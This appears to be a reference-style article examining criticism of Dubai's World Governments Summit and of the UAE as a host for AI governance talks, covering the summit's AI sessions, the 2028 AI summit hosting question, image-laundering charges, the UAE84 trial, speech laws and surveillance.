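# Criticism of the World Governments Summit and of the UAE as a Host for AI Governance

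## The World Governments Summit and its sessions on AI governance

The World Governments Summit is a yearly meeting in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where heads of state, ministers, company executives and academics discuss government, public policy and technology. It began in 2013 as the Government Summit and took its present name ahead of the 2016 edition. Since 2018 it has also held sessions on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

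Critics object both to the summit and to the UAE as its host. They argue that the UAE jails dissidents and watches its residents closely, that events like this one improve its reputation anyway, and that such a state is a poor host for talks on AI rules. How much of this criticism applies to the summit depends first on who runs it and what it produces.

### Who runs the summit and who attends

UAE ministers lead the summit. The chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, is minister of cabinet affairs. One of the two vice chairs, Omar Al Olama, is minister of state for artificial intelligence, digital economy and remote work applications, and the other, Ohood Al Roumi, is also a minister of state. Some reference works nevertheless list the summit as a non-governmental organization. That label has a little basis, since the summit has its own permanent organization, with a managing director and a membership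 scheme.

The organization also takes instructions from the top of the government. In June 2026, on the directives of the UAE's prime minister, it announced a regional offshoot for Latin America and the Caribbean, planned for that November, according to Emarat Al Youm's *القمة العالمية للحكومات تنظم "حوار أميركا اللاتينية والكاريبي 2026" في نوفمبر* (2026). International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations have signed on as partners over the years, which gives the meeting some standing beyond the Gulf, but it remains a state event. As host, the UAE government calls the meeting, sets its terms and decides who may come and speak.

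The next edition runs from 1 to 3 February 2027. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *World Governments Summit 2027 set from 1 to 3 February*, also gives the official totals for 2026: more than 6,250 participants, over 500 ministers, more than 700 chief executives and representatives of over 150 governments. The official figure of "over 60 heads of state and government and their deputies" combines more than 45 heads of state and government with more than 15 deputies, according to a breakdown from WAM, the UAE's state news agency, in Nukta's *World Governments Summit 2026 opens in Dubai with record global participation* (2026). The official count of "87 Nobel laureates and internationally recognized scientists" covers winners of various scientific prizes, not only Nobel laureates.

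All of these numbers come from the organizers or WAM. Even so, 45 leaders is a lot for a meeting with no treaty to sign, and more than double the roughly 20 the summit reported in 2023.

### How the UAE is ruled

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which chooses the president from among its members. By custom the president is the ruler of Abu Dhabi, which has most of the oil, and is now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The ruler of Dubai, now Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is by custom vice president and prime minister. The parliament, the Federal National Council, has only an advisory role. The rulers appoint half of its 40 members and choose the voters who elect the other half. Political parties are illegal, and the state has imprisoned people who campaigned for an elected legislature. Roughly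 nine in ten residents are foreigners, whose right to stay depends on a permit.

Ministers such as Al Gergawi and Al Olama answer to the UAE's rulers, not to voters, so no opposition at home can question what the summit costs or whom it invites. The country also has two centres of power. The summit belongs to Dubai, while most of the money and computing power behind the UAE's AI ambitions is in Abu Dhabi.

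### The AI sessions and what came of them

In October 2017 the UAE made Al Olama the world's first minister for artificial intelligence. A few months later, at the 2018 summit, it convened the first Global Artificial Intelligence Forum to identify guidelines for governing AI worldwide and draft policy recommendations. About 100 people took part, including representatives of the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies that issues policy standards), the engineers' association IEEE and private companies. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, ran the discussions under contract. An outside group with some expertise probably ran them better than a ministry would have alone. But The Future Society was a contractor at an event convened by the UAE, and the invited experts could not commit governments to their recommendations.

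*Towards a Future of Responsible AI*, a white paper from the Artificial Intelligence Office in the UAE Prime Minister's Office, gives a much fuller record of a later roundtable. The paper does not date the meeting, but it refers to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as past and to Kathi Vidal as head of the US Patent and Trademark Office, which she left in December 2024. The roundtable must therefore have taken place at the February 2024 World Governments Summit, where Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested the UAE as a testing ground for AI rules.

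The delegate list has 33 names. They include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; Alexander Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and an executive of G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI projects and its deals with US technology firms. Officials from Egypt, Colombia, Lithuania, South Korea and several other countries are also listed. No delegate is listed under the name of an NGO, although Al Olama writes in the foreword that the experts came from "government, academia, industry, and NGOs". The list is divided into "Government" and "Private Sector", with the few academics under "Private Sector".

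Some delegates wanted tools that would let a user ask an AI model why it had made a given prediction. Others explained that the answer nearly always comes down to the training data. A language model picks its next word by ranking thousands of candidates, and it generates any explanation of itself the same way. The meeting therefore concluded that laws on how people use AI are more practicable than laws on what goes into building it. For development, delegates favoured open-source models, whose workings anyone can inspect, and cited the Linux operating system as software that became safe and reliable without strict regulation. They thought heavy-handed rules would push developers towards lax jurisdictions without affecting bad actors.

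Delegates from poorer countries worried that licensing would hold back innovation and skew the models, and one complaint was that only 2% of the text going into language models is in Spanish. Participants disagreed about whether the models understand anything about the world. The paper nonetheless records a "consistent message", which now looks mistaken, that there is nothing to fear from AI because it copes so poorly with the real world.

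The recommendations that came out of all this are broad:

- a universal ethical code for AI, ideally under a body such as the United Nations
- existing regulation as the guardrail, with no new laws for low or non-existent risks
- open-source AI wherever possible
- training for judges and regulators
- more data from under-represented languages and cultures

The document sets no limits on the state. A short chapter on governments and data describes AI as "an indispensable solution" for governments that gather data on virtually every aspect of society. Privacy appears in lists of principles, but the document does not discuss what a government may collect or whom it may watch. That is a large omission for a meeting in the UAE, though a roundtable of ministers and technology executives might well have skipped the subject in any country.

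According to the same white paper, the delegates regarded the UAE as an "ideal convening entity" for a global agreement because it had made AI central to its own government. The paper names no delegate who held this view. Because an office of the host wrote it, the statement is rather weak evidence of what the delegates thought, though it is good evidence of how the UAE wishes to be seen.

By 2026 the AI Forum was one of 25 forums on the programme. None of the five main themes that the World Governments Summit lists for that year mentions AI by name. Khaleej Times' *UAE's distinctive AI approach* (2026) describes a session with three executives: Simon de Montfort Walker of the software company Oracle; Carl Pei of the phone maker Nothing; and Masood Mohamed Sharif, who heads the UAE arm of e&, a telecoms group majority-owned by the federal government. They talked mostly about AI agents, which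 are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and their effect on productivity. On regulation, Sharif called guardrails essential but warned that too many rules would stifle innovation. The speakers closed by praising the UAE's approach. The article does not mention the session adopting any text.

None of these sessions produced anything that binds a government or a company. The summit produces reports (36 of them in 2026), a survey of ministers, and awards, and it gives leaders a place to make announcements. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, used the 2026 summit to announce a plan to keep under-16s off social media, but any such ban is a matter for Spanish law. Al Gergawi maintains that past editions have helped shape policies and strategies in numerous countries. That may be true, since ministers do pick up ideas at conferences, but the Dubai Media Office statement that carries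 the claim contains no example. This thin output weakens both the idea that global AI rules take shape in Dubai and any fear that the UAE is writing them there.

### The AI Summit series and the UAE's claim to host it

Since February 2026, the argument about the UAE as a venue has been broader, because it concerns the AI Summit series as well as the country's own conference. The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with a different government in charge each time. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration.

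The commitments in the AI Summit series are voluntary too, but the series differs from the Dubai summit in ownership. The UAE invites people to its own event in Dubai, and anyone who dislikes the terms can stay away and lose little. The AI Summit is the nearest thing governments have to a shared leaders' meeting on AI, yet each host can run it as it likes. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the series has no secretariat, no governing framework and no transparent way of choosing hosts. Each host government decides how far to let in civil society, meaning independent campaigners, charities and researchers. Bletchley Park admitted few of them. New Delhi gave them sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public, but kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. The paper comes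 from two organizations that campaign for a bigger civil-society role, so it is not disinterested, but the facts it gives about New Delhi are specific. If a host as open as India could exclude civil society for a day, a country where independent groups can barely operate would have even more freedom to do so.

On 19 February 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 AI summit. ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026) quotes him calling the UAE the "incoming host" for 2028 and saying that Switzerland looked forward to having it as a "partner" for Geneva. Two days later, WAM reported that the UAE would host in 2028 and also co-chair the Geneva summit. The report, which appeared as Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), presented the two roles as a sign of international trust in the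 country's approach to AI.

A partner is not the same as a co-chair. India co-chaired the Paris summit in 2025 and hosted the next one, so a UAE co-chair in Geneva would fit the pattern, and the UAE may have assumed it would have that role. However, three Swiss government documents mention no co-chair. *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), issued by the Swiss government on the day of the speech, names two Swiss federal departments as joint organizers and mentions the UAE only because Parmelin had met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. In August, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) settled the theme and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of coordination. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the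 dates as 21 and 22 June 2027. By October, Parmelin was also calling India a "key partner" for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026), so "partner" does not seem to be a formal rank.

The 2028 role has better support, because the Swiss president stated it in public, but it has since become less certain. In March, Hickok and Mohan's group wrote that neither of the UAE's roles had been confirmed. On 6 May, officials from the Swiss communications office, which was helping to plan Geneva, told an online workshop that the UAE and Japan had both "expressed interest" in hosting future summits. This wording suggests that the host had not been settled, but it is limited evidence because it comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), a summary by one of the workshop's organizers and not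 a transcript. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also records Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's intention to host the summit "at the earliest opportunity", which after Geneva would mean 2028.

As of early December 2026, the UAE is the announced host for 2028 and probably still the most likely one. But later Swiss statements have not repeated the announcement, and the series has no body that could make it official. The UAE is also the only source for its co-chairmanship in Geneva.

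## The charge that the summit improves the UAE's image

The summit is expensive to run every year and produces no binding commitments, so the UAE presumably benefits from it in some other way. Critics of the country's big events say they give it a better reputation than it deserves.

### Image-burnishing and ordinary soft power

Every host wants people to think well of it. Hosting is a common way to seek soft power, which is influence won through attraction and prestige rather than force or payment. The 2006 football World Cup is often cited as a success. It improved Germany's reputation and attracted tourists and investors, according to *Exploring the connection between major international events and nation branding efforts*, a student project by Vermont, Meng and Lu for the advisory firm Teneo.

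Image-burnishing means using events, awards or sponsorship to improve a state's reputation while the conduct that harmed it continues. A conference programme alone can't show whether this is happening, because that depends on how the state behaves elsewhere. Critics also speak of whitewashing, or of sportswashing, which MERIP's *Simply Sportswashing* (2022) defines as the use of sporting events to cleanse reputations tarnished by abuses. *The limits of sportswashing* (Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues, 2024) adds that the aim is to create pleasant associations with a state as well as to hide facts. On that view, sportswashing could work even on people who know about the abuses.

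Applied to the World Governments Summit, the charge needs four claims to be true:

- The UAE commits serious abuses and has not stopped.
- It holds events like the summit partly in order to change how others see it.
- The events do change what people think of the UAE, or draw attention away from the abuses.
- The people who attend contribute to this.

There is strong evidence of the UAE's abuses, and fairly strong evidence that it hosts these events to improve its image. The evidence that the events do improve its image is much weaker, and the case against the guests partly depends on that effect.

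### A charge from other events

Human rights groups developed this argument against other gatherings in the UAE. In November 2018 Dubai held the first World Tolerance Summit under the patronage of its ruler, Sheikh Mohammed. Human Rights Watch called the idea of a tolerant UAE government laughable. It pointed to people imprisoned for criticizing the authorities and to Sheikh Mohammed's daughter, Sheikha Latifa, whom UAE forces had forcibly returned after she tried to flee the country. When the summit was held again a year later, Human Rights Watch (2019) said that the UAE could not credibly promote itself as tolerant while it detained men such as the activist Ahmed Mansoor.

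Before that second meeting, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, PEN International and others asked the speakers to withdraw. In a letter that the International Commission of Jurists published as *Don't whitewash the UAE's gross human rights abuses* (2019), they said that promoting the UAE as a capital of tolerance would help silence its prisoners.

The campaign grew for Expo 2020, the world fair that Dubai held from October 2021 to March 2022. The European Parliament urged states to stay away. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2021) described the fair as the latest step in a decades-long effort to whitewash the country's reputation. CIVICUS Monitor's *CSOs expose hypocrisy of the UAE's attempts to project a positive self-image* (2021) records that campaigners delivered a letter from 81 NGOs to UAE embassies. According to CIVICUS Lens, the Gulf Centre and its partners, including the Emirates Detainees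 Advocacy Center, also ran an online "Alternative Human Rights Expo".

Human Rights Watch then made the same complaint about the COP28 climate conference in *UAE Hosting COP28 Amid Longstanding Repression* (2024). The rights group ECDHR has criticized the BRIDGE Summit, which is closer in subject to the AI sessions, in *The BRIDGE Summit and the Paradox of Digital Freedom in the UAE*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) makes the complaint more generally, saying that the UAE has a long-term strategy of improving its reputation, partly by hosting popular events, while it prevents scrutiny of its record.

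Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights and Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) do not appear to have issued a statement against the World Governments Summit, although it is held every year and is older than any of these events. Perhaps a meeting of officials gives campaigners fewer targets than a world fair with many famous brands. Critics of the summit have mostly repeated a charge made against other events.

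Some of this criticism applies well to the summit, since the same government runs it and the strategy that Human Rights Watch describes would cover it. In one respect the charge fits the summit better than it fits Expo 2020 or COP28, because the UAE created the summit and controls the guest list, whereas international bodies chose the UAE to host the other two.

The World Governments Summit lacks the hypocrisy that made the Tolerance Summit so easy to criticize. A government that jails its critics contradicts itself when it holds a conference on tolerance, but not when it holds one on efficient administration, which it may well be good at. A fairer complaint is that the summit can treat government as a matter of technology and service delivery and ignore the limits on state power, as the 2024 AI roundtable did.

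### The abuses and the motive

There is little doubt about the abuses. In March 2025 a UAE court upheld the convictions of 53 activists and dissidents after a mass trial, and Human Rights Watch also reports severe limits on speech, a ban on trade unions and a sponsorship system that leaves migrant workers dependent on their employers. Human Rights Watch has a stake in the case because Mansoor, one of the 53, sits on its Middle East advisory committee. But Amnesty International also found the trial unfair, in *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025*, and it is not disputed that the 53 were convicted.

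The best evidence of motive comes from the UAE's own plans. Its 2017 Soft Power Strategy, which Human Rights Watch quotes, aimed to establish the country's reputation as "modern and tolerant", with cultural and media diplomacy as a central pillar. In January 2021 the cabinet approved a media strategy framework that included the aim to "manage the country's reputation". The 2017 strategy is good evidence that reputation is one of the UAE's reasons for holding events, which is all the charge requires. Human Rights Watch goes too far in thinking that the document makes the whitewashing explicit, because plenty of democracies also want to look modern and tolerant, and that doesn't prove a wish to hide prisoners.

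Commentators have been milder about the summit itself and have seen more than one motive for it. In 2016 Ellen Laipson called it part of the UAE's "relentless pursuit of its global brand" in *Dubai's World Government Summit*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Laipson also saw in the summit a desire to set a more positive agenda for the Arab world, at a time when many Arab governments had failed to provide stability or much freedom.

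Ten years later, the magazine Monocle was more admiring in *Amid heightened geopolitical tensions, the World Governments Summit is a masterclass in soft power*. Monocle had an interest in the event, since it had a café at the venue and its radio station was broadcasting from there. Its writer still found the outcomes diffuse and wondered how much of the talk would travel beyond Dubai. The World Governments Summit reposted the article on its own website, including these doubts. The organizers evidently don't mind the summit being seen as an exercise in soft power, but Monocle meant the phrase as a compliment, so by reposting the article they weren't admitting to anything worse.

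### The Best Minister award

The summit's Best Minister award shows how host and guest can lend each other prestige. Sheikh Mohammed presented the first one in February 2016 to Greg Hunt, Australia's environment minister, for reducing carbon emissions by 93 million tonnes, according to the World Government Summit's *Best Minister in the World praised for efforts towards protecting the environment* (2016). Two months earlier, official statistics had shown Australia's emissions rising by 0.8% in a year, or by 1.3% with land use included.

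Australian politicians mocked the award. SBS's *Make February 10 'Greg Hunt day'* reported that the Labor party headed its press release "Australians left scratching their heads" and that the Greens asked for a public holiday in the minister's honour.

The parties disagreed about who was responsible for the award. The organizers stated on the summit's website that Thomson Reuters had managed it "thoroughly and independently". Hunt told a Melbourne radio station that the Reuters news agency had proposed the award to the UAE and had commissioned the World Bank, the OECD and two consultancies to draw up a list of 100 candidates, according to his *Transcript 3AW Melbourne interview with Tom Elliott*. Thomson Reuters denied initiating the award or designing the selection process and said it had only helped to administer the award, using criteria that the organizers had approved, according to a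 Guardian article preserved in The Baron's *Reuters distances itself from Greg Hunt best minister award*. If Thomson Reuters was right, the organizers controlled the terms and used a respected foreign company's name to make the result look independent.

Greg Foyster suggested in the Australian magazine Eureka Street that the UAE, an oil-rich state, was thanking Hunt for making it look good. Hunt had worked with the UAE on the Dubai Roadmap, a plan to cut ozone-depleting substances, before the 2015 Paris climate conference. That makes the theory possible, but it is weak evidence that the UAE was returning a favour.

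Years later Hunt praised the summit in an interview with WAM, the state news agency, which Zawya carried as *WGS provides free, open discussions of big global challenges*. He said that the summit offered free and open discussion, that its awards encouraged courageous policy and that the ozone breakthrough would have been impossible without the UAE. The UAE imprisons people for social media posts, and the summit had named Hunt the best minister in the world. In 2016, though, the award probably did little for the UAE's image in Australia, where the jokes were about Hunt and emissions. The Guardian article does not mention the UAE's prisoners either, so the ridicule didn't expose the country's human rights record.

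The organizers have since made the procedure more formal. They bar UAE ministers from winning, and they chose the 2022 winner with the consultancy PwC, according to the Dubai Protocol Department (2022). In 2024 a panel of senior officials and company executives judged the shortlist, giving 40% of the score to innovation and 15% to presentation, the Dubai Media Office reported. PwC worked on the award again in 2026, but it provides little independent oversight, since it describes its partnership with the summit as long-standing in *World Government Summit 2026* (2026).

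The 2026 winner was Abdoulie Jobe, Gambia's minister of tourism and culture, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid honours Gambia's Minister of Tourism and Culture* (2026). Hunt argues that recognition matters most in poorer countries, where it can help a good policy survive. That is plausible, and an award can do some good abroad while also improving the host's image.

### Whether hosting changes opinion

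No published study seems to have measured how the World Governments Summit affects opinion of the UAE. The closest evidence comes from sports events and Expo 2020.

Christian Gläßel, Adam Scharpf and Pearce Edwards surveyed more than 2,000 Germans just before and just after the 2022 World Cup opened in Qatar, finishing before Germany's first match so that its result couldn't affect the answers. They report in The Journal of Politics Blog's *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?* that opinion of Qatar hardly changed. Respondents' view of the situation of women there improved, but their view of its influence, organizing ability and treatment of workers did not. However, they became more sympathetic to the Arab world, more critical of the German media and more opposed to boycotts. On Twitter, criticism of Qatar's abuses almost stopped once the opening ceremony began, and complaints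 about hypocritical reporting replaced it. The event may therefore have drawn attention away from the abuses, which would be enough to support the charge even though Germans thought little better of Qatar. A before-and-after comparison over so short a period can't rule out other causes or show whether the effect lasted.

Gerschewski and colleagues tested the effect of different descriptions of the tournament, not of the tournament itself. In the weeks before the World Cup began, they gave people in eight European countries one of three short texts: neutral facts about the tournament, an account of Qatar's human rights problems, or praise for its efficient organization. About 14,000 people then rated, on seven-point scales, whether choosing Qatar was reasonable, whether it would organize the event well and whether its reputation would improve.

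The human rights text lowered the combined score, and the efficiency text raised it by a smaller amount. The gap between them was nearly three quarters of a point, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation. This is a sizeable gap, but some of it is to be expected, because people who have just read that Qatar is efficient will expect a well-run tournament. The texts had much less effect in Germany and Sweden, where most people already viewed Qatar's record negatively, than in Romania and Hungary, where media ownership is more concentrated. Eight countries are too few to show that the media caused this difference.

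*Does Authoritarian Public Diplomacy Work?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Merced, includes a two-round survey conducted around the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Respondents learned good things about China, but their views of the country changed little and in some cases worsened.

The only evidence for the UAE itself comes from rankings, which disagree. Vermont and colleagues compared two of them from around the time of Expo 2020. The consultancy Brand Finance moved the UAE from 17th to 16th in its table of national brands between 2022 and 2023, and up five places to 10th for soft power. It credits Expo with adding $20.6 billion to the value of the country's brand. In the survey-based Anholt-Ipsos index, the UAE slipped from 45th in 2021 to 46th in 2022. Vermont and colleagues conclude that Expo very likely helped, but these figures are too weak to support that.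 A move of one place is probably noise. The $20.6 billion is a consultancy's estimate of commercial value and doesn't measure what people think of the country's conduct.

None of this applies directly to a conference. Few members of the public follow the World Governments Summit, and the ministers and executives who attend can easily find out about the UAE's record. If the summit changes anything, it probably does so among these attendees, through warmer relations, business deals or a willingness to let the UAE host a larger event, such as the 2028 AI summit. Public opinion surveys would not detect these effects.

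Critics can also use these occasions against the host. CIVICUS Lens gives the example of the UAE police chief Ahmed Naser Al-Raisi, whose election as president of Interpol in 2021 brought wide coverage of torture allegations against him. In the Qatar experiment, too, the human rights text had the strongest effect. Rights groups have left the summit alone, which may have made it a safer investment for the UAE than Expo 2020 was.

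### The responsibility of those who attend

Critics disagree about what a guest should do. The signatories of the 2019 letter wanted speakers to cancel. For Expo 2020, Human Rights Watch said countries should either call on the UAE to free those it holds for peaceful speech and to open its jails and courts to independent monitors, or not take part.

For companies, the charge relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect firms to check whether they risk contributing to harm. In *NBA Risks Sportswashing Through Its UAE Ties* (2026), about the American basketball league, Human Rights Watch says such harm includes helping a state's reputation in a way that distracts from abuses. The same reasoning would apply to firms that sponsor the summit or help to run it. The principles do not cover visiting ministers, whose job includes meeting unpleasant governments.

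Guests often say they raise human rights in private. CIVICUS Lens argues that their public silence is a condition of partnership. Outsiders can't easily check either claim.

The case against guests also depends on the summit having some effect. If it distracts nobody, a minister who speaks there has contributed very little, and with so many ministers attending, one more makes little difference. The case is stronger against people who supply the prestige directly, such as a head of government whose visit leads the coverage, a consultancy that helps to pick a prize-winner, or a prize-winner who praises the host to its state news agency.

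### Replies from the UAE

The closest thing to an official answer came on the summit's opening day in 2026, when Anwar Gargash, diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, said on stage that much of the online criticism of the country came from automated accounts and coordinated campaigns. Gokulan, in *'Anti-UAE campaigns' are bot-driven noise, says Anwar Gargash*, reports that his main example was a fall in hostile tweets about Sudan from around 45,000 a day to about 3,000 when Yemen became the issue. Gargash added that it would be unwise to dismiss every criticism.

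The example doesn't show that those accounts are fake, though many of them may well be. Real people also drop one subject when another takes over the news, and Gokulan's article gives no source for the numbers. The argument also doesn't apply to Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International, which publish under their own names and cite court rulings. It supports the critics a little on motive, since a senior official was using the summit to defend the country's reputation before an international audience.

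*The World Governments Summit offers an alternative vision to the Middle East* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, defends the summit on its practical results. It calls the event a frequent catalyst for change and lists new transport initiatives, a G42 computing centre and a platform to help scientists track their work and find funding. These were all launched or announced that same week, and the editorial does not follow up on any from earlier years. It also praises Tamm, Abu Dhabi's online platform for public services, without connecting it to the summit. Solid results would give guests a better reason to go, but they wouldn't refute the charge, because a useful event can still improve the image of an abusive state.

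The editorial is more persuasive about the region. The National contrasts a politics of technology and better services with one of sectarian and tribal conflict, and presents the summit as an alternative for people in the Middle East. Laipson saw much the same purpose in the summit in 2016. The argument is serious because a prosperous and well-run Arab state can offer its neighbours an example, but The National leaves out the UAE's own political prisoners.

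## Surveillance, speech laws and open debate at events in the UAE

The UAE's prisoners are relevant to its suitability as a venue as well as to its image. People at a meeting on AI rules must be able to arrive and leave safely, criticize the host and talk to each other in private, and some of them should be independent campaigners and journalists. States are among the main users of AI for surveillance and policing, and delegates can't do much about this if they are afraid to mention it. The UAE does badly on all of these conditions, although most of the evidence comes from its courts, its airports and other organizations' conferences rather than from the World Governments Summit.

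### Ahmed Mansoor and the UAE84 trial

Ahmed Mansoor, a poet and blogger, was the last Emirati human rights defender working publicly in the country when the authorities arrested him in March 2017, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for offences that included "harming the reputation of the state". In December 2023, while Dubai was hosting COP28, prosecutors brought terrorism charges against him and dozens of others, many of them already in prison after a mass trial in 2013. The second case, which campaigners call the UAE84 trial, ended in July 2024 with another 15-year sentence for Mansoor. He was still in prison in November 2026, with sentences totalling 25 years, according to PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*, which also cites reports that his isolation cell has no bed or drinking water.

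The case centred on the Justice and Dignity Committee, which human rights groups describe as an independent advocacy group formed in 2010. *Abu Dhabi Federal Appeals Court convicts defendants* (2024), a WAM report published by Aletihad, gives the government's account, in which the committee was a terrorist organization whose leaders belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood and wanted to reproduce the deadly unrest of other Arab states. The court gave 43 people life sentences for founding and running it, and five others ten years for laundering money. WAM says the court held ten hearings, the defendants had lawyers who could cross-examine witnesses in public sessions, and the evidence included confessions and technical reports.

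Mansoor must be one of the five people sentenced to 15 years. WAM describes their crime as cooperating with the organization Reform Call, or al-Islah, and advocating for it "in articles and tweets". WAM adds that they knew the organization meant to act against the country, but it mentions no violent act by any of the five. Even the official account therefore gives some support to the critics' main point about Mansoor, that he is in prison largely for what he wrote.

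In January 2024, a dozen UN experts wrote to the government about allegations that interrogators had used torture to obtain the confessions. The Geneva Observer's *United Arab Emirates Rejects UN Concerns on Mass Trial* reports that the UAE replied in April that the allegations were wrong and its judiciary independent. A UN source quoted in the article called the reply "very generic and broad". An activist in the article says the hearings were secret, which contradicts WAM's account.

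Critics also object that the state tried people twice for the same conduct. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, prosecutors offered no new evidence, and the 2013 trial had already convicted at least 60 of the defendants over the same committee. The government answers that running the committee was a different crime from the one in the first trial. The objection is hard to dismiss as hostile propaganda, because the Abu Dhabi court accepted it for 24 defendants, dropping charges of funding and collaboration against them because of their earlier trial. The attorney general appealed, and a year later, on 26 June 2025, the Federal Supreme Court gave all 24 life sentences, on the ground that these were independent crimes with heavier penalties (Aletihad, *Federal Supreme Court*, 2025).

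The Supreme Court had already upheld the other 53 convictions on 4 March 2025, at what Human Rights Watch calls the first and only hearing of the appeal. By WAM's count, 83 of the 84 defendants are now convicted. That total must include six companies, which WAM counted among the "convicted individuals" in Aletihad's *Federal Supreme Court rejects appeals in 'Terrorist Justice and Dignity Organisation' case*. The other 77 are people, 67 of whom have life sentences.

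### Speech laws and the risk to visitors

The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law allows up to life in prison for advocating a change in the system of government online. It also bans anything that may "offend a foreign state", according to Human Rights Watch. Under that wording, a speaker at an AI meeting who posted slides attacking another government's use of facial recognition could be breaking the law. A prosecution over conference slides is unlikely, but UAE courts have jailed people for posts that seem no more dangerous. In 2020 Ahmed Etoum, a Jordanian living in the UAE, got ten years for Facebook posts about Jordan's royal family and government. The journalist Tayseer al-Najjar got three years in 2017 for posts he had written before he moved to the country. The judgment also cited remarks he had allegedly made to his wife by phone, without explaining how the authorities had obtained records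 of the calls.

The poet Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi was in Syria, not the UAE, when he posted a video criticizing Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Lebanon extradited him to the UAE in January 2025, and a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced him to ten years on 27 August 2026. Stockwood (2026), in *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon*, reports for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights that the president pardoned him about a week later. He had by then spent 20 months in detention.

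The UAE authorities have detained some foreigners at Dubai's airport. In January 2025 they arrested Mohammed Farouk Salman, a Sudanese opposition politician, there, and by the end of the year they had still not told his family where he was, according to Amnesty International. In June 2025 officials detained and ill-treated an Indian woman who was changing planes in Dubai and worked for an organization that documented abuses of migrant workers. They released her without explaining the legal basis for her detention. Amnesty International names neither her nor her employer, perhaps to protect her, so the case is hard to check. A South Sudanese political commentator was still in prison without charge a year after his arrest, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026).

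Surveillance and speech laws in the UAE mainly endanger people who document abuses in the Gulf or oppose governments in the region. Tens of millions of people pass through Dubai every year without trouble, and a visiting minister or chief executive runs almost no risk. A serious discussion of surveillance at an AI meeting would need to include some of the people most at risk.

An event organizer in the UAE would find few independent local groups to invite, and Human Rights Watch says that none are left. Residents also have to be careful about contact with exiles. In January 2025 the government designated 11 dissidents and their relatives as terrorists, and anyone in the UAE who communicates with them risks life imprisonment, according to Human Rights Watch.

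### Limits on filming and posting in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states. The same day, UAE prosecutors warned residents against sharing rumours or content from unknown sources. On 6 March the attorney general also warned them not to photograph the places that had been hit.

Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026) gives the authorities' reasons for the arrests. They arrested some people for posting genuine footage of missile interceptions, which they said could cause panic and expose the country's defences. They arrested others for fabricated clips, some made with AI, or for praising a hostile state. Deliberately spreading misinformation that threatens public security carries at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000).

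The UAE's measures went much further than the restrictions many countries under missile attack would impose on, for example, fake videos of explosions, which can do real harm in a war. Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026) counts at least 375 arrests announced between 3 March and 8 April. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by press freedom and digital rights groups, attributes the same number to the Abu Dhabi police alone and mentions 35 other people whom the attorney general sent for trial, so the national total may be higher. In March the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on the conflict. Meta restricted them, although it found that the posts broke none of its own rules. The public prosecutor also blocked accounts on X, including one belonging to Al Arabiya, which is a Saudi state-owned channel,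 not a dissident outlet.

Influencers in the UAE had already needed a licence since mid-2025, as the German broadcaster DW reports.

These arrests are directly relevant to AI policy because rules against deceptive AI-generated media are a common proposal, and the UAE enforced its own in the same campaign as a ban on true footage. The February 2027 summit will be the first since the arrests. A session there on deepfakes should discuss how such rules can end up covering accurate reporting, but a speaker based in the UAE would take a risk by raising it.

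### Oyoon and Pegasus

Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", is Dubai's camera network. It compares footage with databases of face photos and can track a person across the city, according to Human Rights Watch. Face and iris scans at the airport's "smart gates" are optional, but the system can still identify visitors who decline, using data that officials collect from everyone on arrival. Dubai's ruler has boasted of more than 300,000 cameras, as well as drones, with a goal of "zero crime".

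The network's existence and purpose are therefore not in doubt, but Human Rights Watch gives no example of police using it to follow a conference guest. Still, delegates can't count on meeting a local source unseen in Dubai. Police in some democracies use facial recognition too, but there courts, newspapers and opposition parties can challenge them. AI rules might also restrict the technology. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. Delegates discussing such a ban at a summit in Dubai would be within view of the host's cameras.

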